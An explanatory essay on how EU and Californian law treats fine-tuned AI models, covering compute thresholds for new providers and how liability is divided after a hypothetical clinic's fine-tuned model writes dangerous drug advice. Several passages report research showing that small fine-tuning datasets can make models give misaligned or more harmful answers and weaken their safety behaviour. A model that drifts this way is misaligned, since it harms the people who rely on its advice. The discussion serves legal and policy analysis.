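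The modifier's duties as a new provider depend on whether the original model has systemic risk. If it doesn't, the modifier only has to document its own changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it does, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and take on heavier duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

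The rule never applies to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines count any further training by that company as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, for example, would normally count as one model, although the extra training more than doubled the score on a hacking test. Moonshot would have to update its documentation and, if the model has systemic risk, reassess that risk, but it would not have to start again as the provider of a new model.

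Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. Customers of Google's service never hold the weights, so Google might count as the modifier, although it knows less about the intended use than the customer does.

### A calculation for a small dataset

A common estimate is that training takes about six calculations per weight for every token processed. For a model with N weights, the ratio between fine-tuning on D_mod tokens and pretraining on D_orig tokens is therefore

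C_mod / C_orig ≈ 6N·D_mod / 6N·D_orig = D_mod / D_orig

Model size cancels out, so only the number of tokens matters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens each uses 2.7 million tokens, and the threshold is about 1.9 million times that.

The fixed thresholds are lower but still far out of reach. The table compares them for the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models.

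| Model | Original computing power | Threshold, in calculations | Used by this fine-tuning | How many times more it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Known | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 million |
| 8 billion weights | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 260,000 |
| 405 billion weights | Known | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 million |
| 405 billion weights | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 510,000 |

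Training on the data five times instead of once would reduce each figure in the last column to a fifth. Using LoRA would increase the figures, because it needs somewhat less computing power than full fine-tuning. Neither makes a practical difference. If the software firm fine-tuned Llama on clinical letters of 500 tokens each, it would need 10 billion letters to reach 5 trillion tokens, which a hospital that writes 100,000 letters a year would take 100,000 years to produce.

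Yet small fine-tuning datasets can change a model's behaviour broadly. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers about unrelated subjects. Springer's team made a small model more harmful by fine-tuning it on 100 maths problems. The computing power used in fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

The underlying principle might still apply to such a model, because computing power is only an indication of whether a change is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission assesses each modification case by case, but criticises the lack of detail about what makes a change significant. In its answers to common questions, however, the Commission describes the one-third threshold as though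 it were decisive. The principle's wording also fits poorly, because a model that starts recommending violence has not necessarily become more general or more capable. The Commission would have to argue that the model's systemic risk had changed, which is hard to show for a small model that one hospital uses.

### Reasons for the high threshold

The Commission wants most businesses to be able to adapt models without taking on a model provider's duties. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might meet the threshold for those duties, and described the threshold as mainly forward-looking because modifiers may use more computing power in future. It made the threshold relative so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage.

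Model counts support its concern about the burden. As of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ calculations and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Han and Takahashi counted about 2,700 published models derived from just four small ones. A much lower threshold could turn thousands of small firms and hobbyists into model providers.

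Lowering the threshold would also achieve little for most models. A firm that became the provider of a modified Llama 3.1 8B would have to describe its training data and write a copyright policy, but would not have to test whether the model still refused harmful requests. If the modified model goes into a high-risk system, the rules for such systems will require testing however little computing power the firm used. The high threshold matters more for models with systemic risk, because a firm that crosses it must test the model.

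The Commission's reasoning is less convincing for those models. The Commission argues that a modifier above the threshold should take on the heavier duties because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. That suggests the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes. The experiments on fine-tuning give little support for this, since researchers with the weights and the data often couldn't predict how fine-tuning would affect much smaller models.

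Critics have proposed other ways to divide these duties. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, suggested in 2025 that regulators combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. Williams and colleagues argue that rules should require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. They think direct duties for modifiers may be justified where a modifier could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

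A test based on risk would better match the evidence but would be harder to apply. A firm can count its tokens before training but can measure a change in behaviour only afterwards. That measurement may also depend on the benchmark, the judge and the random seed, so two honest firms with the same model could reach opposite conclusions about their legal status. Restrictions imposed by the original developer would work for hosted services, but a developer that has published its weights has no practical way to enforce them.

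The computing thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that reviewing them was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note. If the Commission raised the threshold for systemic risk, the fixed threshold for modifiers of systemic-risk models would also rise.

### How California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning

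California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

California therefore adds the computation used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, while the Commission compares the two amounts. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ calculations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model becomes a frontier model under SB 53. In the EU, the model would already have exceeded the threshold for systemic risk before the extra training, which would not make it a new model.

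The outcome is different if another company does the extra training. In the EU, that company becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk, because its 3 × 10²⁵ is more than a third of the original model's 8 × 10²⁵. In California it probably has no duties, because SB 53 counts only the computing power that a developer itself has used or intends to use. Without that condition, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a single example might count as a frontier developer.

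Frontier developers have to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, which may help firms that build on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law imposes no duties on a software firm that fine-tunes Llama on loan decisions, or on a bank that uses the result to turn down applicants.

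## Who should answer for a harm that no party foresaw?

A company can meet every duty that the AI Act or SB 53 sets in advance and still face a claim from somebody its model has hurt. Who pays for the harm is a matter of liability law, much of which depends on what somebody could have foreseen.

In a hypothetical case, a German clinic downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 of its own discharge letters, all in German. Its doctors check the German letters the model writes and find them good. Months later, a nurse asks the model for a letter in Portuguese for a patient who has just started taking a blood thinner. The letter recommends ibuprofen for pain, which can cause serious bleeding when combined with a blood thinner. Nobody at the clinic reads Portuguese, so nobody catches the error, and the patient follows the advice and ends up in hospital. The model's provider had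 tested the original model in Portuguese but did not know the clinic's version existed.

### Negligence and foreseeability

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinic failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Courts judge care by the risks that a reasonable person in the clinic's position would have foreseen. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

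B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that loss. Suppose a Portuguese-speaking doctor could read 300 test letters in 25 hours for €3,000, and a serious bleed would cost €100,000 in compensation. Skipping the test is negligent if it would have cut the chance of such an injury by more than three percentage points.

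Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows where unpredictability causes trouble. If nobody can tell whether fine-tuning has made the Portuguese letters more dangerous, nobody can assign a value to P. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued in 2020 that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite this view and Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. In the clinic's case, these are split between the provider, which knows how the original model performed in Portuguese, and the clinic, which decides what the model is used for.

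Causation is also hard to prove, though open weights help. An expert can run the nurse's request many times through the original model and the clinic's version. If the original gives the dangerous advice in a share r₀ of its letters and the clinic's version in a larger share r₁, the chance that fine-tuning was responsible for this particular letter is roughly

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If fine-tuning raises the risk of an error from 1% to 10%, the probability that it caused a given error is 90%. If the risk rises from 4% to 6%, that probability is only 33%, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that English and American courts apply, even though fine-tuning has increased the risk by half. The patient might do better to argue instead that the clinic was at fault for sending a letter that nobody there could read.

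### Product liability and strict liability

Other kinds of liability depend less on foresight. Under product liability, a maker is responsible for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the maker was. Strict liability in its fullest form does not require even a defect. In many countries, for example, anyone who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage that results.

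| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the injured person has to prove | Carelessness, harm and the link between them | A defect, harm and the link between them | Harm and its link to the activity |
| Whether it helps the defendant that nobody foresaw the harm | Usually | In the EU, only if nobody could have discovered the defect | Usually not |

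The boundary between negligence and product liability varies by country. In product liability cases, American courts often ask whether a safer design would have reduced foreseeable risks, which is partly a negligence test.

Defects are also hard to define in a product that inevitably makes occasional errors. If the clinic's tool makes fewer serious mistakes than its doctors do, one bad letter might not show that the tool is defective. Reed and colleagues suggest, as a workable standard for regulators, that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A tool could meet that standard and still injure people, who would then have no claim based on its quality.

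### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by listing software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. The preamble includes AI systems as software, whether customers run the software themselves or use it through the cloud.

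A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in the instructions.

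The clinic would probably count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It would not matter if public funds paid for its services. A firm also becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies somebody else's product outside that company's control and then supplies it or puts it to use. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

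- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk

Computing power plays no part in this test, unlike in the Commission's one-third threshold for model providers, so 5,000 letters could be enough.

A modifier can defend itself by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. For example, a workshop that replaces a bicycle's brakes shouldn't have to pay for a cracked frame. This defence works badly for a language model, because fine-tuning can change the whole model's behaviour and nobody can say which weights produced the advice about ibuprofen. The clinic's best evidence would be that the original model makes the same mistake just as often.

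The provider's position is less clear. It is liable if its model was a defective component that made the clinic's tool defective. It can argue that the defect probably arose after the model's release, but not if a substantial modification within its control caused the defect. The directive treats a modification as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, so a patient could argue that a licence permitting fine-tuning puts the clinic's changes within the provider's control. The provider would answer that allowing anyone to modify the model is not control in the ordinary sense. That seems the more natural reading, but courts have yet to decide. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so if the model falls under that exception, only the clinic would be liable.

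The rules on evidence are the directive's most direct response to opacity:

1. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court can protect trade secrets and demand that the defendant present the material in an understandable form.
2. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
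3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. One example of excessive difficulty in the preamble is a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Opacity normally hurts whoever has the burden of proof, and the directive moves much of that burden from the patient to the companies.

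A manufacturer still escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. This is called the development-risk defence, and member states may exclude it in some cases. The defence would hardly help the clinic if the ibuprofen error was common, because a Portuguese-speaking doctor with a sample of letters would have noticed it. The clinic would have a better argument if the error appeared once in 100,000 letters, or only after an unusual cue.

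If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full sum from either, and no contract can remove that right. The companies then settle between themselves how much each pays.

### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If a bank's fine-tuned lending tool turns down applicants because of their ethnic origin, those applicants have to rely on other laws.

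Wrong advice may be a difficult case even when it injures somebody, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though a column in it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The clinic could argue that its letter is also only information. The patient could reply, with good reason, that the defect lies in the software that wrote the letter, and that the preamble recognises that software can cause damage when it runs.

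In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, but pressure to revive it grew in 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects this pressure to incidents with AI agents that raised the issue of harm during pre-release testing. The revised Product Liability Directive exempts a manufacturer that has not yet released its product or put it to use.

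### Three early cases

Courts have begun to rule on harm from AI systems, but none of the best-known decisions concerns fine-tuning.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The British Columbia tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded the man about C$650 in damages.

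The decision supports the principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers through a machine. It is weak evidence of how courts will treat unforeseeable errors, because a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, the airline gave no details of how the chatbot worked, and anyone could have found the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's web page.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot character. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of his mother's claims. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also allowed the negligence claim. A claim that Google was liable as a component maker survived too, because the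 complaint alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app.

At that stage the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether its makers could have foreseen the death. For model providers, the claim against Google matters most, because it shows that an American court may let a case proceed against a company further up the supply chain. But Google had allegedly helped build the product, unlike the provider in the clinic's case.

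The Munich case concerned AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. When people searched for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam, the summary said the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The publisher complained that the AI had mixed in information about unrelated firms. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content, and so was liable only if someone had told it of an obvious violation.

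In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements or face fines of up to €250,000 (LG München I, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries are newly worded text, that they contain claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court also rejected the idea that users should have checked the answer themselves (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

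The ruling is too limited to support Vetrugno's conclusion that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for that system's output. It is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. German courts can also grant injunctions without finding the defendant at fault. The court could therefore order Google to stop without deciding whether Google should have foreseen the error, which would matter in a negligence claim for damages.

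### Putting the duties on providers

One view is that providers should bear most of the responsibility. They hold the original weights, the training data and the test results, and most have more money and expertise than the firms that build on their models. A single improvement by a provider can protect the patients of thousands of clinics. If providers had to pay for harm that occurs after fine-tuning, they would have a reason to develop safety training that still works after it.

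According to Williams and colleagues, such duties might require a provider to fine-tune its own model before release to see what goes wrong, leave a margin in its safety assessment for later changes, check who its customers are and monitor what they do. Many providers already claim to do some of this. But providers might respond to the duties by banning modification or watching their customers closely, and several of the measures are impractical once anyone can download the weights.

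Providers also have difficulty predicting what each modifier will do. To cover every combination of 20 training-data languages, ten kinds of document and three training recipes, a provider would have to produce 600 fine-tuned models. Testing each in 20 languages would take 12,000 tests. The clinic needs to test only one model, in the few languages its patients speak.

In the clinic's case, a provider-only rule would make the provider pay for harm caused by a letter it never saw, written by a fine-tuned version of its model that it did not train, for a use it did not know about. The clinic would have little financial reason to test its Portuguese letters or have someone read them. The case for making the provider pay is much stronger if it knew from its own experiments that fine-tuning in one language often damages medical advice in others and did not disclose this.

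### Putting the duties on deployers

The clinic chose the task, the training data and when to send the letter. It knew that some of its patients spoke Portuguese and that nobody on its staff did. *Moffatt* also supports holding the clinic liable, since the airline had to answer for its chatbot regardless of who had built it. Making deployers liable is also simple for patients, who know which clinic treated them but may never have heard of the company that trained the model. Clinics already carry insurance against medical mistakes.

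Williams and colleagues add that the modifier may be able to foresee the risks of a modification more easily than the provider can, particularly when the modification serves one field. For example, a clinic knows better than a model developer that patients on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen.

The objection is that this can make deployers pay for defects they could not have found. Reed and colleagues, who study regulated businesses such as banks, describe the result as liability for risks that the user can't understand or control. Suppose the original model already gave the dangerous advice in Portuguese and the provider's tests had shown it. If only the clinic had to pay, the provider, which had the most useful information, could stay silent without bearing any of the loss. Contracts can make this worse, because a large provider can write terms that make its customers bear the losses,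 and licences for open-weight models usually disclaim liability. A small clinic may also be unable to pay for a serious injury if the damages exceed its insurance.

On the facts given, however, the clinic has a weak case, because even without understanding the model it could tell that it was sending medical advice nobody had read.

### Dividing duties by knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues propose assigning responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated user would remain primarily responsible, but developers and integrators would answer for their own part. These four criteria divide responsibility fairly clearly in the clinic's case.

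| | Provider | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Trained the model to write Portuguese | Changed the weights and sent the letter |
| Knowledge | How the original model performed in Portuguese; what research has found about fine-tuning | Which languages its patients speak; that nobody had read the letter |
| Control | None over a downloaded copy | Full control over training and use |
| Capacity to prevent | Could publish its test questions and results, and warn about fine-tuning | Could test in Portuguese, block the language or hire a translator |

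Most of the responsibility falls on the clinic, and some on the provider if it withheld something useful. If the provider hosted the model, it would bear more of the responsibility, because it would hold the fine-tuned weights and could test them.

This approach fits the facts best, but it is the hardest to apply. The four criteria have no fixed weights, so two judges could divide the same loss differently. An injured patient might have to sue several companies, each of which blames the others. Reed and colleagues also recognise that several reasonable choices can interact to cause a failure for which nobody is fully to blame. Suppose the provider published its tests and the clinic ran them in Portuguese, but the model still failed on a combination of drugs that the tests did not cover. Both companies would have behaved well, so the patient would get nothing if compensation depended on blame.

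The solution is to separate compensating the patient from dividing the cost between the companies. Under the revised directive, a patient can collect the whole sum from any liable company. A court could then use the four criteria to decide how much the clinic recovers from the provider. This does not help if neither company is liable, for example because the court finds no defect.

### Strict liability whoever could foresee the harm

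Under a strict rule, the patient would not have to show that anybody was careless or that the model was defective. The main argument for this rule is that it would be unfair to leave the patient with the loss from a harm nobody foresaw, since the clinic and the provider gain from the tool and the patient had no say in its use.

The rule also gives companies a reason to look for unknown risks. Under negligence law, a clinic that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that such a firm therefore has no financial reason to do less of a risky activity, whereas a strictly liable firm pays for every accident and has to ask whether the activity is worthwhile at all. The clinic would have to ask whether it should write Portuguese letters by machine.

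Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament made a version of this case in October 2026, when they called for AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, as makers of other products are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful model to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. Her reply addresses the call for more regulation better than the call for compensation, because the AI Act gives an injured patient no right to damages.

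A stronger objection is that strict liability for AI alone could favour a more dangerous alternative. Suppose letters written by doctors injure ten patients in every 100,000, and three of them can prove negligence. A tool that injures five would halve the harm, but the clinic would have to pay five claims instead of three, so it might sensibly keep having doctors write the letters. Insurers may also struggle to price a risk that nobody can estimate, and would probably charge small clinics more than the average loss justifies.

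Strict liability settles whether the patient gets paid, but lawmakers must also decide who is liable and how to divide the cost. The provider has little reason to improve its model if only the clinic is liable, and the clinic has little reason to check its letters if only the provider is. Strict liability fits best where the harm is physical and the victim had no choice, as here, and less well where a chatbot gives a customer a wrong price.

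### Proposals for downstream developers

Williams and colleagues focus on rules that would apply before anyone gets hurt. They recommend voluntary guidance for modifiers in addition to the duties on providers, and would add direct duties on modifiers only if monitoring showed that modified models were causing enough harm to justify them. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused an injury.

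If lawmakers do regulate modifiers, the researchers sketch a test to keep the number small. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was itself regulated and one of two further conditions applied:

- the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, and did so knowingly
- the modifier had some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk

Such a reason might be a warning from the provider, a large gain in ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. Modifiers covered by the rules would have to register with an authority and show either that their changes kept the risk acceptable or that they had reduced it, for example by confining the model to a restricted setting.

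The proposal's rules probably would not apply to the clinic, because its small model might not be regulated, it did not mean to weaken any safeguard, and it used very little computing power. This is reasonable for rules aimed mainly at grave dangers such as chemical weapons, but the proposal therefore offers little protection against one unsafe letter, which would remain a matter for liability and medical law.

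Relying on what the modifier knew also discourages testing, because a clinic that never tests its model for side effects will seldom learn anything that would make the rules apply to it. The incentive to avoid testing is weaker if published research already gives every modifier a reason to suspect a problem.

### Foreseeable in kind

Negligence law does not require anyone to foresee an accident in every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left a manhole open in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

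A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal took a narrower view of liability. A factory worker had knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the injury came from an eruption a minute or two later, when the cover broke down chemically in a way that nobody then knew was possible. The court held that the employer was not liable.

Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that a model trained on German letters would give wrong advice about ibuprofen in Portuguese. It was easier to foresee that a model might behave worse in a language that nobody tested after fine-tuning, because researchers have known since 2023 that harmless data can weaken safety behaviour. They later found this even in languages absent from the training data.

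A defence lawyer could fairly reply that most of these studies measured compliance with harmful requests, which is a different failure from a mistake about two drugs. There is less direct evidence that fine-tuning damages medical advice, and little of it concerns languages. A court that followed *Doughty* could treat the two failures as different kinds of harm.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on what was known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a spinal anaesthetic had paralysed two patients in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into it through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Nobody knew of the danger until later, so the hospital was not negligent. Lord Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but he added that storing the drug in the same way would be negligent once the danger was known.

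On this reasoning, a firm that fine-tuned a model in 2022 could say it had no warning. By late 2026, a provider or specialist software company can hardly say that. It is less reasonable to expect a small clinic to follow machine learning research, so the clinic could still say it had no warning unless the provider's documentation mentioned the problem.

Anyone who modifies models professionally can now foresee that fine-tuning may change a model's safety behaviour, including in untested languages, but not how much or in which direction. This research matters little for the clinic in the example, because sending unread medical advice was already risky before safety drift was known. It matters more if the clinic cites the provider's tests in Portuguese as an excuse, because those tests were run on different weights.

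### Duties that would follow

Retesting is the most obvious duty. The clinic should test every language in which the tool may write, or block those it doesn't test, both before using its model and after retraining it. If a bilingual doctor reads 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no serious errors, the true rate of such errors in similar letters is probably below 1%. Testing five languages at €3,000 each would cost €15,000 each time. Blocking them costs far less, but a Portuguese patient who gets a letter in German may misunderstand it, so the clinic would need a translator.

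Providers could make retesting easier through disclosure. Williams and colleagues recommend that providers supply or suggest tests for modified models, which would help the clinic more than a general warning that fine-tuning may have side effects. A provider could also publish what happened when it fine-tuned the model itself on ordinary data. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility spread over many companies. That is true for flaws that arise only when one company's model is fine-tuned on another's data, because neither company has a flaw to disclose before the fine-tuning.

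Audit access lets somebody else check. Reed and colleagues point to British financial rules, under which a firm that outsources important work must ensure that its supplier reports significant problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives auditors access to data and premises. Suppliers responded with standard terms for financial customers. Health regulators could ask for something similar from clinics that use hosted models. A clinic that downloads a model has nobody to negotiate with, but it can keep the original weights, its own checkpoint, the training letters, the test results and a log of requests. Without these, it would struggle to rebut a presumption that its tool was defective.

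Incident reporting would most help other users of the same model. If the clinic tells the provider about the ibuprofen letter, and the provider warns everyone it can reach, the next such injury will be foreseeable. Williams and colleagues suggest such reports in their voluntary guidance. But a report is also evidence against whoever makes it. Reed and colleagues note that problems found through monitoring for one regulator can become proof of breaches under several other laws. Lawmakers could encourage reporting by providing that a prompt report does not count as an admission of fault, while leaving the patient's claim intact. A public register of incidents would reach more clinics than private warnings, because a provider of open weights doesn't know who has downloaded them.
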